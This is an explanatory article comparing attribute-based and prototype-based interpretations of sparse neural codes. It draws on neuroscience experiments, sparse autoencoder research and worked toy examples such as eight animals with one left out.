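# Whether sparse neural codes represent abstract features or similarity to prototypes

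## Sparse codes, categories and two kinds of unit

A neural code maps items, such as objects, words or sounds, to patterns of activity in a population of units. The units may be neurons in a brain, artificial neurons in a trained network, or features learned by a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite another network's activations as a sparse sum. In a sparse code, each item activates only a small share of the units, and different items activate different subsets.

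Sparseness alone does not determine what the active units represent. On one view, each unit represents an attribute that many categories share, such as "striped", so a zebra and a tiger activate some of the same units. On another view, each unit's activity reflects how closely the whole input resembles a stored prototype, such as a typical zebra, so a tiger activates the zebra unit only to the extent that it looks like a zebra. On a third view, the two are ends of one scale. The choice matters most when an input belongs to a category new to the system, and it also affects how researchers should label the features they find inside trained networks.

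### Between one unit per object and a fully distributed code

Földiák (2002), in *Sparse coding in the primate cortex*, describes a code by its activity ratio, the fraction of units active at any one time. A local code has the lowest possible ratio because each item has a single unit of its own. A computer keyboard works this way, with one key for each character, if we ignore the Shift and Control keys. Neuroscientists call a hypothetical neuron that represents one familiar person in this way a "grandmother cell". In a dense code, such as binary ASCII for keyboard characters, about half of the units are active for each item. Ratios above one half need no separate treatment, because swapping each unit's active and inactive states brings the ratio below one half without losing information. Sparse codes fall between local and dense codes, usually much closer to local ones.

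The number of items a population can tell apart grows enormously from local to dense codes. With N on/off units, a local code can represent N items, a code with exactly k active units N!/(k!(N − k)!), and a dense code 2^N. For 100 units, that gives 100 items with one unit active, about 75 million with five active, and roughly 10^30 for the dense code. Most of the dense code's capacity is useless in practice, since no animal or machine will ever meet that many distinct situations.

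In return, sparseness makes patterns easier to store. A simple associative memory stores pairs of patterns by strengthening the connections between units that are active together, and patterns that share many active units interfere with one another. Rolls and Treves (1990), in *The relative advantages of sparse versus distributed encoding for associative neuronal networks*, estimated how many patterns such a memory can hold when a fraction a of the units is active in each. For on/off patterns and neurons with a firing threshold, the number grows roughly as 1/a² when a is small, so cutting a from 10 per cent to 1 per cent raises it about a hundredfold. They found one exception to this gain, in which neurons respond linearly and the learning rule also weakens a connection when the sending neuron fires below its average rate while the receiving neuron is active.

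Sparse codes are also easier to read out than dense ones. A readout is the rule that turns the units' activities into a decision, and the simplest useful one is a weighted sum followed by a threshold. Földiák notes that such a rule can compute a much larger fraction of all possible input–output functions when the inputs are sparse, so a single layer of adjustable connections is more likely to suffice. Dense inputs tend to need several layers and many training trials. Local codes are the easiest to read, and a network can attach any response to a locally coded item in one trial, but nothing learned about one item carries over to another. In a sparse code, learning carries over only between items whose patterns overlap.

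These advantages hold even for patterns with no meaning. Földiák compares two codes with the same activity ratio. In one, each item gets a random subset of the units. In the other, each unit represents a meaningful property, and an item activates the units for the properties it has. The random code can show only whether a given item is present, while the meaningful code also shows how similar two items are and in what respect, and can handle new items by generalising along the relevant properties. Foldiak and Endres (2008), in *Sparse coding*, call the second kind an explicit code and illustrate it with a forest scene, where the response to a tiger should depend on the part of the pattern that signals the tiger and not on the part that signals the colour of the leaves.

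However, "meaningful property" is loose enough to cover both sides of the dispute. Földiák's examples from the visual cortex range from angles and curves to object components and whole faces. Sparseness narrows the options only at its limit, when just one unit may be active at a time. *Emergence of unique hues from sparse coding of color in natural scenes* (2026) points out that a sparse model of colour ordinarily describes a shade as a mixture of a few basis colours, but at this limit it becomes a form of clustering that assigns each shade to one category.

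### Features, prototypes and exemplars

Psychologists have argued over a parallel question about how people represent categories. On the classical account, a category is defined by features that are necessary and sufficient for membership. Wittgenstein objected that games have no single feature in common, only overlapping similarities. Prototype theories answer this objection by representing a category with a central or average member and assigning a new item to the category whose prototype it most resembles. In exemplar theories, people instead store the members they have met and compare a new item with all of them. Zubek and Kuncheva (2018), in *Learning from Exemplars and Prototypes in Machine Learning and Psychology*, treat items as points and similarity as closeness, and argue that from a technical standpoint the two families differ only in how many points stand for a category. The number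 can matter when one category varies more than another. Watermelons vary in size more than basketballs do, so a sphere halfway between the two average sizes is more likely to be a watermelon, but comparing it with the two averages alone would not show this.

Neither side of the psychological debate corresponds exactly to a side of the debate about units. A code built from attribute units does not have to use the classical account's strict definitions, since a readout can count stripes as evidence for "zebra" without requiring them. A unit that responds to one remembered zebra works in the same way as a unit that responds to the average zebra, except that its response peaks in a different place.

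### Two response functions

Both kinds of unit take their input from a representation space, in which each input is a point x whose coordinates are the activities of some population of units. In a trained network this might be one layer. An attribute unit computes

max(0, w·x − b)

where w is a direction in the space and b is a threshold. The product w·x measures how far x lies along w. Below the threshold the unit is silent, and above it the activity grows steadily. Movement at right angles to w has no effect. This is direction tuning.

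A prototype unit computes

exp(−‖x − p‖² / 2σ²)

where p is the prototype, ‖x − p‖ is the straight-line distance from the input to the prototype, and σ sets how quickly the response fades. The activity is 1 when the input coincides with p and falls off on every side. This is local tuning.

A two-dimensional example shows the difference. Let the attribute unit have w = (1, 0) and b = 0.5, and let the prototype unit have p = (1, 0) and σ = 1. The input (1, 0) gives 0.5 in the attribute unit and 1 in the prototype unit. Moving the input two steps further along w, to (3, 0), raises the attribute unit's response to 2.5 and lowers the prototype unit's to 0.14. Moving it two steps sideways instead, to (1, 2), leaves the attribute unit's response at 0.5 but again lowers the prototype unit's to 0.14. A prototype unit's response falls with any departure from its prototype, including an excess of the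 property that makes the prototype distinctive.

An attribute unit is active throughout a half-space, meaning everywhere on one side of a flat boundary, while a prototype unit is strongly active inside a ball. One attribute unit can cover everything striped, which would take many prototype units, but it cannot isolate a cluster of inputs surrounded by other clusters, as a single prototype unit can. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that standard sparse autoencoders have half-space units and introduces an alternative, SpaDE, whose units compete according to their distance from learned prototypes. Prototype units with Gaussian responses need some form of competition or a cut-off to produce a strictly sparse code, because a Gaussian never reaches zero.

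The prototype formula treats all coordinates of the input as equally important, which is often wrong. *Improving the Performance of Radial Basis Function Networks by Learning Center Locations*, by Wettschereck and Dietterich, describes this problem in networks of Gaussian units, whose centres can be read as prototypes. The task was to pronounce English words letter by letter from a window of seven letters, where the middle letter matters most. With ordinary distance, the network got 57.7 per cent of letters right on validation data. When it also learned a weight for each coordinate, the figure rose to 62.4 per cent, and the largest weights fell on the middle of the window. Learning the positions of the centres helped far more, raising the figure to 72.2 per cent, apparently in part for the same reason, since the centres came to differ from one another mainly in the coordinates that mattered.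 If all weights but one are zero, a Gaussian unit responds to a single property rather than the whole input, but it is still locally tuned.

### Form of tuning and content

That limiting case shows that attribute units and prototype units differ in two separate ways, in the form of their tuning and in what they signal. Attribute units, as defined here, have direction tuning (their activity grows along a direction) and signal something that many categories share. Prototype units have local tuning (their activity peaks at a point) and signal something tied to one category. The mathematics doesn't require these pairings, and both of the other combinations occur in recent work on trained networks.

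Avidan, Lee and Sompolinsky (2026), in *Sparse Prototype Code Underlies Classification and Prediction Across Modalities*, supply one of them. They average a network's representations of all the examples of a class, such as leopards, to get the class's centroid, scale the centroid to length one, and score each new input by its projection onto the result. They call this a prototype classifier, and the content does belong to a single category. The form is direction tuning all the same: an input that lies twice as far out along the leopard direction gets twice the leopard score, however far it has moved from the average leopard. (The researchers compute these scores from the whole representation. No single neuron has to carry one.)

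*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes the opposite mixture. Some of the concepts it studies are continuous, such as temperature, and trace curves in a language model's representation space. Some learned features "tile" such a curve, each responding to its own range of values. Each of these features responds most strongly at one point on the curve, like a prototype unit, but it represents a property, such as moderate temperature, that soup, weather and bathwater can all have.

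| | Content shared across categories | Content tied to one category |
|---|---|---|
| **Direction tuning** | A "striped" unit whose activity grows with the boldness of the stripes, on any animal | The "leopard" score of Avidan and colleagues, a projection onto the class average |
| **Local tuning** | A unit that peaks at one temperature and fades for hotter and colder things, as in the tilings of Bhalla and colleagues | A unit that peaks at a typical zebra, like a Gaussian unit of Wettschereck and Dietterich centred on that category |

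Calling the centres in the bottom right cell prototypes is an interpretation. In the basic version of Wettschereck and Dietterich's networks, a clustering algorithm placed the centres without using the correct answers, so a centre could sit among inputs from more than one category.

Evidence about what a neuron represents often reveals little about the form of its tuning, and vice versa. For example, concept cells in the human brain respond to a particular person across very different pictures, which is evidence about what they represent but doesn't settle the form of their tuning. The form is also hard to establish because the two kinds of unit can respond alike. The squared distance from an input x to a prototype p is ‖x‖² + ‖p‖² − 2p·x, so if all inputs have the same length, the distance depends only on the projection of x onto p. A Gaussian unit centred on p and a direction-tuned unit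 pointing at p then rank every input in the same order. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to use inputs that lie beyond the prototype in the same direction and check whether activity keeps growing, as it would in a direction-tuned unit, or falls, as it would in a Gaussian unit.

### Eight animals, one left out

A small example shows how each code handles something new. An animal can be described by three yes/no attributes (striped, large and winged), which give eight possible combinations. The representation space has one coordinate per attribute, 1 for yes and 0 for no, so a zebra, which is striped, large and wingless, is at (1, 1, 0). Suppose a system has encountered the other seven combinations but not this one.

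The attribute code has three units, one per coordinate. The seven known animals include striped and plain, large and small, and winged and wingless ones, so the system could learn all three units without seeing a zebra. The zebra activates the "striped" and "large" units but not the "winged" unit, a pattern that no other animal in the set produces. A simple readout that adds the "striped" and "large" activities and subtracts the "winged" activity can also pick out the zebra, which scores 2 while no other animal scores more than 1.

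The prototype code has seven units, one for each known animal. With σ = 1 they respond to the zebra as follows.

| Prototype | Striped, large, winged | Attributes that differ from the zebra | Response to the zebra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 0.61 |
| Chipmunk | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.61 |
| Eagle-owl | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0.61 |
| Mouse | 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 0.37 |
| Swan | 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 0.37 |
| Wasp | 1, 0, 1 | 2 | 0.37 |
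| Canary | 0, 0, 1 | 3 | 0.22 |

A winner-take-all readout, which keeps only the most active unit, fails for the zebra. The horse, chipmunk and eagle-owl units tie at 0.61, and breaking the tie by chance or by noise would mislabel the zebra as one of those animals.

The graded pattern across all seven units, however, is unique to the zebra, because each known animal drives its own unit to 1 and the zebra drives none above 0.61. The zebra's attributes can also be recovered from this pattern. Taking logarithms turns the responses back into squared distances, which are 1 for the horse, chipmunk and eagle-owl, 2 for the mouse, swan and wasp, and 3 for the canary. The chipmunk and the mouse differ only in stripes, and the zebra is closer to the chipmunk, so it has stripes. It is closer to the horse than to the mouse, so it is large, and closer to the mouse than to the canary, so it has no wings.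 The prototype code therefore keeps all the information about the new animal, and that information is lost only in the winner-take-all readout.

Keeping the graded signal makes the code less sparse, since all seven units are active to some degree. Narrower tuning makes the code sparser but weakens the signal. At σ = 0.3, the units for the three nearest prototypes respond at about 0.004 and those for the next three at about 0.00002, and a little noise would hide these differences. The attribute code in this example is not sparse either, since half of its units are active on average. It would become sparse only if the list of attributes were much longer and few of them applied to any one animal.

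The example also favours the attribute code because the new animal combines attributes the system already has. An elephant would be (0, 1, 0), the same as the horse, so neither code could separate the two until the representation space gained a coordinate for trunks.

### Three kinds of generalisation

"Generalisation" covers at least three abilities, and a code can be good at one and bad at another. The most familiar is recognising new members of known categories. Suppose a slightly small horse with faint markings is at (0.2, 0.9, 0). The horse unit responds at 0.98 and the mouse unit, which is next, at 0.65, so winner-take-all gives the right answer. An attribute code with a suitable readout also gets it right.

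Few-shot learning means learning a new category from a handful of examples. A prototype code can do this straightforwardly by averaging the examples and placing a new unit at the average. One zebra is enough to add an eighth prototype to the seven above, which removes the three-way tie. An attribute code can learn from the same zebra by attaching the name to the pattern (1, 1, 0). With real images, the main difficulty for both codes is that a few examples may give a poor estimate of the category.

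In zero-shot recognition, the system has no examples of the new category, only a description such as "a large striped animal without wings". The attribute code can use the description directly, since each attribute corresponds to a unit and the description therefore gives the expected pattern. A prototype code has no examples to average. It can still succeed if the description is converted into a point in representation space, where a new prototype unit could be placed, or into the graded pattern that such an animal would produce across the existing prototypes. Either conversion requires knowing how "striped", "large" and "winged" correspond to positions in the space.

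## The case for attribute units

The neuroscientist Horace Barlow developed the classic argument for a code of shared, meaningful elements over about forty years. It starts from the redundancy of sensory input. Much of the input is predictable from the rest because neighbouring points in an image tend to have similar brightness, edges continue, and the same kinds of object recur. Barlow (1961) proposed three hypotheses about what the relays along a sensory pathway do, and gave most space to the idea that they recode redundant input so that fewer nerve impulses carry the same information.

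Recordings suggested that single neurons could be the elements of such a code. In 1959 Jerome Lettvin and colleagues reported that the frog's retina has five classes of output neuron, each responding to a different pattern of light in space and time. Barlow (1969) recalled in *Pattern Recognition and the Responses of Sensory Neurons* that he hardly believed this at first, even though he had worked on the same cells. By 1972 he was proposing that a small number of active "cardinal cells" represent what an animal perceives, each signalling something about as complex as the meaning of a word.

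A word can name an attribute ("striped") or a category ("zebra"), so cardinal cells could represent either. Barlow's account of how the units should relate to one another favours attributes. In *Redundancy reduction revisited* (2001), he describes a factorial code, in which the units are active independently of one another in the animal's normal environment. The probability of any combination is then the product of the probabilities of its parts. If 10 per cent of the animals in some place are striped and 20 per cent are large, 2 per cent should be both. If the true figure is 8 per cent, the excess is what Barlow called a "suspicious coincidence", a sign that something in the environment, such as a herd of zebras, makes the two attributes occur together. Independent units also make learning flexible. Barlow argued in *Unsupervised Learning* (1989) that an animal with such units can learn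 to associate something with a logical function of them, such as "striped and large but not winged".

Suspicious coincidences are also a reason to add units for categories. Hinton and Sejnowski (1999), in *Unsupervised learning*, give the example of noses and mouths. These occur together far too often to be independent, but they are roughly independent given that a face is present. A face unit in a higher layer of a network can therefore account for the correlation between the nose and mouth units below it. This makes Barlow's principle compatible with attribute units at one stage and category units at the next.

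### Learning features from natural scenes

Barlow's argument describes a good code without giving a procedure for finding one. Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), supplied a procedure and applied it to photographs. They modelled each small image patch I as a weighted sum of learned patterns φ, called basis functions:

I(x, y) ≈ Σᵢ aᵢ φᵢ(x, y)

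The coefficient aᵢ is the activity of unit i, and it changes from patch to patch, while the basis functions stay the same for all patches. The procedure looks for activities and basis functions that minimise

E = Σ [I(x, y) − Σᵢ aᵢ φᵢ(x, y)]² + λ Σᵢ S(aᵢ/σ)

The first term is the reconstruction error, summed over pixels. The second is a penalty on activity, with λ setting its weight and σ its scale. Olshausen and Field tried three forms of S, including log(1 + x²), with similar results. In each form, the penalty is lower when activity is concentrated in a few units than when it is spread over many. With σ = 1 and the logarithmic form, the penalty is 0.69 for one unit at 1 and 0.81 for two units at 0.71, although the sum of squared activities is the same.

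Inference comes first. For a given patch, the basis functions stay fixed and the activities settle according to

daᵢ/dt = bᵢ − Σⱼ Cᵢⱼ aⱼ − (λ/σ) S′(aᵢ/σ)

Here bᵢ measures how well the patch matches basis function i, and Cᵢⱼ measures the overlap between basis functions i and j. Units with overlapping basis functions inhibit one another, so the unit that best accounts for a piece of the patch tends to suppress the others. The last term shrinks all activities towards zero, and it shrinks weak ones proportionally more than strong ones.

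The basis functions then change on a slower timescale, each by a small multiple of aᵢ(I − Î) averaged over many patches, where Î is the reconstruction. The basis functions of active units therefore change in ways that reduce the reconstruction error. The procedure must also control the length of the basis functions. Otherwise they could grow without limit while the activities shrank, which would lower the penalty without making the code sparser.

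Olshausen and Field first tested the procedure on artificial images made from known sparse components, and it recovered them. They then trained 192 basis functions on 16 × 16 pixel patches from ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American northwest, using about 400,000 patch presentations. Nearly all the functions came to look like short edges or bars, each with its own position, orientation and scale. They resembled the receptive fields of simple cells, neurons in the primary visual cortex that respond to such edges, though their average length-to-width ratio was 1.3, compared with about 2 in the cortex. Principal component analysis, which finds uncorrelated patterns without requiring sparseness, had not produced such localised features.

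These are attribute units. An edge at a given place and angle can belong to a zebra, a fence or a tree, and the match bᵢ grows with the contrast of the edge, as direction tuning requires, although competition from other units makes the final response more selective. Olshausen (1996), in *Learning Linear, Sparse, Factorial Codes*, also connects the procedure to Barlow's ideal. Minimising E approximates a search for the set of independent, rarely active causes most likely to have produced the images, assuming that the causes add linearly and the noise is Gaussian.

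Olshausen and Field's model assumes that images are linear sums of features, which limits how far their result supports the wider view that sparse codes represent abstract features. Objects in a scene hide one another instead of adding together, and Hinton and Sejnowski note that a linear model cannot represent this adequately. Olshausen and Field left the more complex responses found later in the visual pathway as an open problem. Their experiment shows that sparseness can yield shared edge features, which are far less abstract than attributes such as "striped" or "large".

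### Counting combinations

Another argument for attribute units is that a few of them can distinguish many categories. Since n on/off units have 2ⁿ possible patterns, ten attribute units can distinguish up to 1,024 categories, and twenty can distinguish more than a million. An attribute code can also represent a new combination of familiar attributes, like the zebra among the eight animals, without adding a unit, whereas a code with one prototype unit per category needs a new unit for each new category.

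2ⁿ is an upper limit, because real attributes are correlated (few large animals have wings) and many combinations never occur. The comparison with prototypes also depends on how the units are read out, since the graded pattern across seven prototype units was enough to identify the zebra.

Barlow himself later saw a more serious problem with using few units. Although log₂ R on/off units are enough to tell R inputs apart, an animal also needs to know how often each input occurs, for instance to learn which events predict food. In the simpler of two models that Barlow and Tony Gardner-Medwin studied, reliable and efficient estimates of these frequencies needed about R units. For 1,024 kinds of animal, that means roughly a thousand units instead of ten. No unit in the attribute code is active only for zebras, so the animal has to estimate how often zebras occur from units that tigers, wasps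 and horses also activate. It can correct for the average error this overlap causes, but it cannot remove the extra variability. Adding modifiable connections between the units reduced the number required, though it remained far above log₂ R.

A factorial code would avoid the problem, because the frequency of "striped and large" could be found by multiplying the frequencies of its parts. However, the attributes of a natural category occur together more often than chance predicts, so the product is wrong for the combinations an animal most needs to count. Overlap does no harm when two inputs call for the same response, as lions and leopards do, because what is learned about one should then carry over to the other. The counting argument therefore supports attribute units for telling things apart and sharing what is learned, but gives only weak support for using them to keep separate records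 of each category.

### Reading an attribute under new conditions

If the brain represents an attribute in the same format across situations, a readout trained to detect it in some situations should work in others. Neuroscientists test this with cross-condition generalisation. They train a linear readout to distinguish the two values of one variable using only some of the experimental conditions, then measure its accuracy on the rest. Ordinary cross-validation is a weaker test because it holds back trials but trains on every condition.

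A toy experiment with two contexts and two images shows the difference. The table gives each unit's activity in three possible codes.

| Condition | Attribute code (2 units) | Mixed code (2 units) | One unit per condition (4 units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context 1, image A | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| Context 2, image A | 1, 0 | 1, 2 | 0, 1, 0, 0 |
| Context 1, image B | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0 |
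| Context 2, image B | 1, 1 | 2, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 |

Suppose a readout learns to distinguish the two contexts using only image A. In the attribute code, it relies on the first unit, which works equally well for image B. In the code with one unit per condition, it learns to compare the first two units. Both are silent for image B, so the readout performs at chance on that image, even though a readout trained on all four conditions would be perfect. Researchers call a variable's representation "abstract" when a readout trained on some conditions also works on conditions left out of training.

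Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The Geometry of Abstraction in the Hippocampus and Prefrontal Cortex*, applied the test to two monkeys. On each trial a monkey saw one of four images and had to hold down or release a button. A correct response earned a reward for some images but not for others. The correct action and the outcome for each image depended on which of two hidden contexts was in effect, and the context switched without warning. The team recorded 1,378 neurons, 629 of them in the hippocampus and the rest in two regions of the prefrontal cortex. In both areas, several variables passed the test at the same time, including context, which nothing on the screen indicated.

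The same populations also supported many other distinctions. Four images in two contexts make eight conditions, which can be divided into two groups of four in 35 ways. If the population consisted of only one attribute unit each for context, action and reward, the eight conditions would form the corners of a cube, and a linear readout (a weighted sum with a threshold) could make just 7 of the 35 divisions. Bernardi and colleagues found representations that were both abstract and high-dimensional, so linear readouts could recover a large number of divisions. The neurons must therefore have carried more than three separate attributes, either because they signalled others, such as the identity of the image, or because some responded to particular combinations.

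Courellis, Minxha and colleagues (2024), in *Abstract representations emerge in human hippocampal neurons during inference*, ran a similar experiment with 17 neurosurgical patients with electrodes in their brains. On each trial, patients saw one of four images and pressed one of two buttons. When the hidden context changed, the correct button changed for every image, so a patient who understood the task could infer all the new answers from a single mistake. Among about 2,700 neurons in the hippocampus, amygdala, medial frontal cortex and ventral temporal cortex, only those in the hippocampus represented several task variables in an abstract format at the same time. This geometry appeared only once patients had learned to make the inference, whether by trial and error or from spoken instructions. This link to behaviour makes the result stronger evidence than decoding alone, but it does not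 establish that the geometry causes the inference.

Neither experiment shows that single neurons are attribute units, because the test applies to a population. In the mixed code of the table, neither unit signals context or image on its own, and the first unit is most active for a single combination, context 2 with image B. But the sum of the two units is 1 in context 1 and 3 in context 2, whichever image is present, so a readout trained on image A transfers perfectly to image B. The mixed code is the attribute code rotated and enlarged, and rotation changes what each unit responds to while preserving the geometry. Chericoni, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position*, found mixed coding of this kind in people chasing virtual prey with a joystick. Individual hippocampal neurons responded to mixtures of the participant's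 own position, the positions of prey and predator, and gaze direction, but the geometry of the population still allowed generalisation.

Prototype units can also pass the test. In one example, four Gaussian units with σ = 1 sit at the corners of the attribute code's square. The readout is trained by taking the difference between the population's responses to image A in the two contexts. For image B, it still separates the contexts by 89 per cent of its margin on image A. With σ = 0.3, the figure falls to 0.8 per cent, a margin that a little noise would obscure. An abstract geometry is therefore good evidence against a population of narrowly tuned units, one for each condition, but it does not show whether the units are attribute units, mixtures or broadly tuned prototypes.

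### Useful cues without names

Critics of attribute codes often object that many useful cues have no name. People recognise a horse partly by the line of its back and the way its legs meet its body, and a list of attributes such as "large" and "has hooves" leaves most of this out. A code restricted to the list would lose information that a comparison with stored representations of whole horses would keep.

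Defenders can reply that an attribute unit must represent a property shared across categories, but that the property doesn't need a name. Olshausen and Field's edges have no names beyond descriptions of their position, angle and scale, and many of the facial dimensions that some monkey neurons track have no names either. A learned code can include as many such properties as its input supports.

Unnamed attributes, however, don't help with zero-shot recognition unless someone works out how they relate to words. They also make it harder to test the view that units represent attributes. If any direction in representation space can count as an attribute, that view is close to the much weaker claim that units are tuned to directions. Supporting the stronger claim requires evidence that the same unit responds to the same property in members of different categories.

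### Recovering attributes from data

A deeper objection is that the data may not be enough to identify the attributes. Suppose two independent attributes each follow a Gaussian distribution with the same spread. Plotted against each other, the examples form a round cloud that looks the same after any rotation. A learner without labels therefore can't distinguish the true axes from a rotated pair. When the attributes are mixed nonlinearly, there are even more ways to produce independent units that don't correspond to anything real.

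Sparse attributes are easier to find. If each attribute is usually near zero, the examples cluster along the axes in the shape of a cross, and rotating the cross visibly changes it. Olshausen and Field's penalty uses this, because it is smaller when activity lies along one axis than when the same amount is spread over two.

In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt (2026) derive conditions under which a network recovers such hidden variables, which they call latents. In their model, n latents produce each input through an unknown function that is nonlinear but invertible. A network with m units learns to predict class labels, whose log-odds depend linearly on n′ independent combinations of the latents. If m is at least n′, every network that reaches the lowest possible loss represents those combinations linearly, at least in the part of its activity that the readout uses. If m is smaller,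 the best network is generally nonlinear and distorts the latents. Simulations with n′ = 8 matched this prediction. With fewer than eight units, a nonlinear network beat a linear one, and with eight or more, both reached almost zero error.

Linear recovery still allows each unit to carry an arbitrary mixture of latents, as in the mixed code in the table. Zhou and Klindt prove that each unit carries exactly one latent under stricter conditions. There must be as many units as latents, and all of the latents must matter for the labels. The latents must be non-negative and, within each class, independent and exponentially distributed. The units must also have non-negative activities with fixed variance, and use as little energy (average squared activity) as possible.

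The energy condition favours one latent per unit because a unit that mixes latents uses more energy, measured as average squared activity, for the same variance. Take two independent exponential latents, each with mean 1 and variance 1. A unit that copies one latent has variance 1 and an average squared activity of 2. A unit that adds the two, each with weight 0.71, also has variance 1, but its mean is 1.41 and its average squared activity is 3. In simulations, networks with non-negative units converged on one latent per unit when the latents were sparse and non-negative, though slowly. The result held under moderate violations of several assumptions but deteriorated markedly when latents could be negative.

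The theorem supports direction tuning more directly than it supports attribute units. Each unit's activity grows in proportion to its latent, but that latent could be "striped" or "zebra present". Zhou and Klindt offer the result as a possible explanation of grandmother cells.

Their other route can recover the latents even if individual units don't carry individual latents. It assumes that the classes depend on the latents only through a smaller set of mixtures, and that at most k latents are active in any input. The latents are recoverable if the mixing maps no nonzero pattern with 2k or fewer active latents to zero. The limit is 2k because two inputs with at most k active latents each can differ in at most 2k latents. If no such difference maps to zero, inputs with different latents always produce different mixtures. A sparse decoder that is given the mixing can then work out which latents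 are active, even when there are more latents than units.

Finding the mixing rule without examples of the latents is harder. Zhou and Klindt used sparse dictionary learning to do this. The average correlation between recovered and true latents reached about 0.86 with one latent active per input and fell notably as more became active. This is a difficulty for the attribute view, because attributes are useful in combination. With only one active per input, sparse coding becomes clustering, and the difference between an attribute and a category largely disappears. The network whose activity the dictionary analysed had also learned from class labels, so even this result was not wholly unsupervised.

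Defenders of attribute units can still point out that the labels named classes, so nobody had to tell the network which inputs were striped. Zhou and Klindt's theory says that learning to name enough categories can make the underlying attributes linearly readable. They also cite earlier work in which the way inputs change over time identifies individual latents, up to their order. An animal watching a moving scene would therefore have information that separate photographs lack.

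## The case for prototype units

A system that uses a prototype code can store some of the objects it encounters and describe everything else by its resemblance to them, without having to discover which attributes underlie its inputs. The cognitive scientist Shimon Edelman developed this idea for vision in the 1990s and called it the Chorus of Prototypes. *Representation is representation of similarities* (Edelman, 1998) sets out the theory, and *Visual recognition and categorization on the basis of similarities* (Edelman and Duvdevani-Bar, 1997) reports its main experiments.

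### Fixing a position by landmarks

In Chorus, an object's similarities to a few reference objects give its position in a space of shapes, much as distances to three landmarks give a place's position on a flat map, as long as the landmarks don't lie on one line. An object can have a position in this space without belonging to any familiar category.

Some algebra shows how much such a list contains. For an input x and two prototypes p and q,

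‖x − q‖² − ‖x − p‖² = 2x·(p − q) + ‖q‖² − ‖p‖²

The right-hand side depends on x only through its projection onto the line from q to p. Each pair of prototypes therefore gives the signal of one direction-tuned unit before its threshold. This is why comparing the chipmunk with the mouse revealed the zebra's stripes. In a space of d dimensions, d + 1 landmarks in general position provide d independent directions, so the distances to them determine the input exactly. With fewer landmarks, some inputs become indistinguishable. For example, knowing the distances to two landmarks on a map leaves two possible places, one on each side of the line through them.

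Edelman's case for using only a few landmarks rests on the claim that related shapes vary in only a few ways. Edelman and Shahbazi (2012), in *Renewing the respect for similarity*, give the example of a duck, a goose and a chicken. Gradually morphing one into another produces a plausible bird at every step, so these shapes form a smooth surface of few dimensions inside a much larger space. They also cite a theorem by Jean Bourgain to argue that a small number of prototypes roughly preserves the distances between objects. However, Bourgain's construction uses distances to randomly chosen sets of points, and the distortion it allows grows with the number of points placed, so it offers little assurance about any particular choice of ten objects.

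### From an image to ten similarities

Edelman and Duvdevani-Bar built their system for computer-generated images of three-dimensional models. Each object was uniformly grey, had a standard size and appeared alone at the centre of a white background. The first stage had 200 receptive fields, each of which computed a Gaussian-weighted sum of the brightness in one elongated patch of the image. Each image became a list of 200 numbers, a point in a 200-dimensional representation space.

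Distances in this space mix shape with viewpoint. A cow seen from the side can be closer to a horse seen from the side than to the same cow seen head-on. To separate the two, the system has one trained module for each reference object, with output

y(x) = Σₜ wₜ exp(−‖x − vₜ‖²/σ²)

Each vₜ is a stored view of the object, and the weights wₜ were trained to give a constant output for every view of the module's own object and zero for the other reference objects. A single Gaussian peaks at one view, but the weighted sum forms something like a ridge through all the views, so the output stays roughly level as the object rotates but drops as its shape changes. Training against the other objects also makes the module rely more on the measurements that distinguish shapes.

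Each module as a whole is a prototype unit in the sense used here, although its reference is one particular object rather than a category average. The ten reference objects, drawn at random from a commercial database, were a cow, a cat, two upright figures, a tuna, two cars, an F-16 fighter, a fly and a *Tyrannosaurus*. The outputs of the ten modules together form the code for any image.

Edelman and Duvdevani-Bar first tested whether the system could recognise its own reference objects from new angles. They used 169 views of each object, covering 60 degrees to either side of a standard view, horizontally and vertically, and trained the modules on about a tenth of them. Choosing the object whose module was most active gave the wrong answer for 10 per cent of views. A second network that read all ten outputs reduced this to 6 per cent, so even for familiar objects the less active modules carried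 useful information.

### Sorting 43 new objects into categories

The main test used 43 new objects, such as a buffalo, a marlin and an F-15, from categories that each had at least one reference object. The system had to assign every view to the right category.

Two kinds of mistake stood out: the fly module responded strongly to upright figures, and the tuna module responded more strongly to aircraft than the F-16 module did. Edelman and Duvdevani-Bar therefore scored the results under three sets of labels: the original ones, a set that counted the fly as a figure, and a set that also gave the tuna and the F-16 the same label. In a separate experiment, people who judged similarity by shape alone also grouped the fly with the figures and mixed the aircraft with the fish. This gives the new labels some independent support, but they were based on the system's errors, so the original labels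 are the stricter test.

A winner-take-all readout was wrong for 45 per cent of views under the original labels. The table shows the errors of three other readouts, each applied to both the ten-number code and the 200 measurements.

| Readout | Code | Original labels | Fly as a figure | Tuna and F-16 merged too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote among the nearest of many stored views | 10 numbers | 41% | 31% | 29% |
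| | 200 numbers | 37% | 34% | 32% |
| Nearest centroid | 10 numbers | 20% | 17% | 15% |
| | 200 numbers | 30% | 25% | 23% |
| Vote among the nearest training views | 10 numbers | 23% | 16% | 14% |
| | 200 numbers | 23% | 22% | 20% |

The nearest-centroid readout averaged the training views of each reference object and gave each new view the category of the closest average. Given the same ten-number code, this readout made fewer than half as many errors as winner-take-all.

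An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that a new aircraft produces outputs of 0.8 in the tuna module and 0.7 in the F-16 module, so winner-take-all labels it a fish. Suppose also that views of the F-16 average 0.8 in the tuna module and 1.0 in the F-16 module, while views of the tuna average 1.0 and 0.3. The new aircraft is then 0.3 from the F-16 average and 0.45 from the tuna average, so the nearest-centroid readout correctly labels it an aircraft. A module that responds to almost everything can often have the highest output, but it does little harm to a readout that compares whole patterns.

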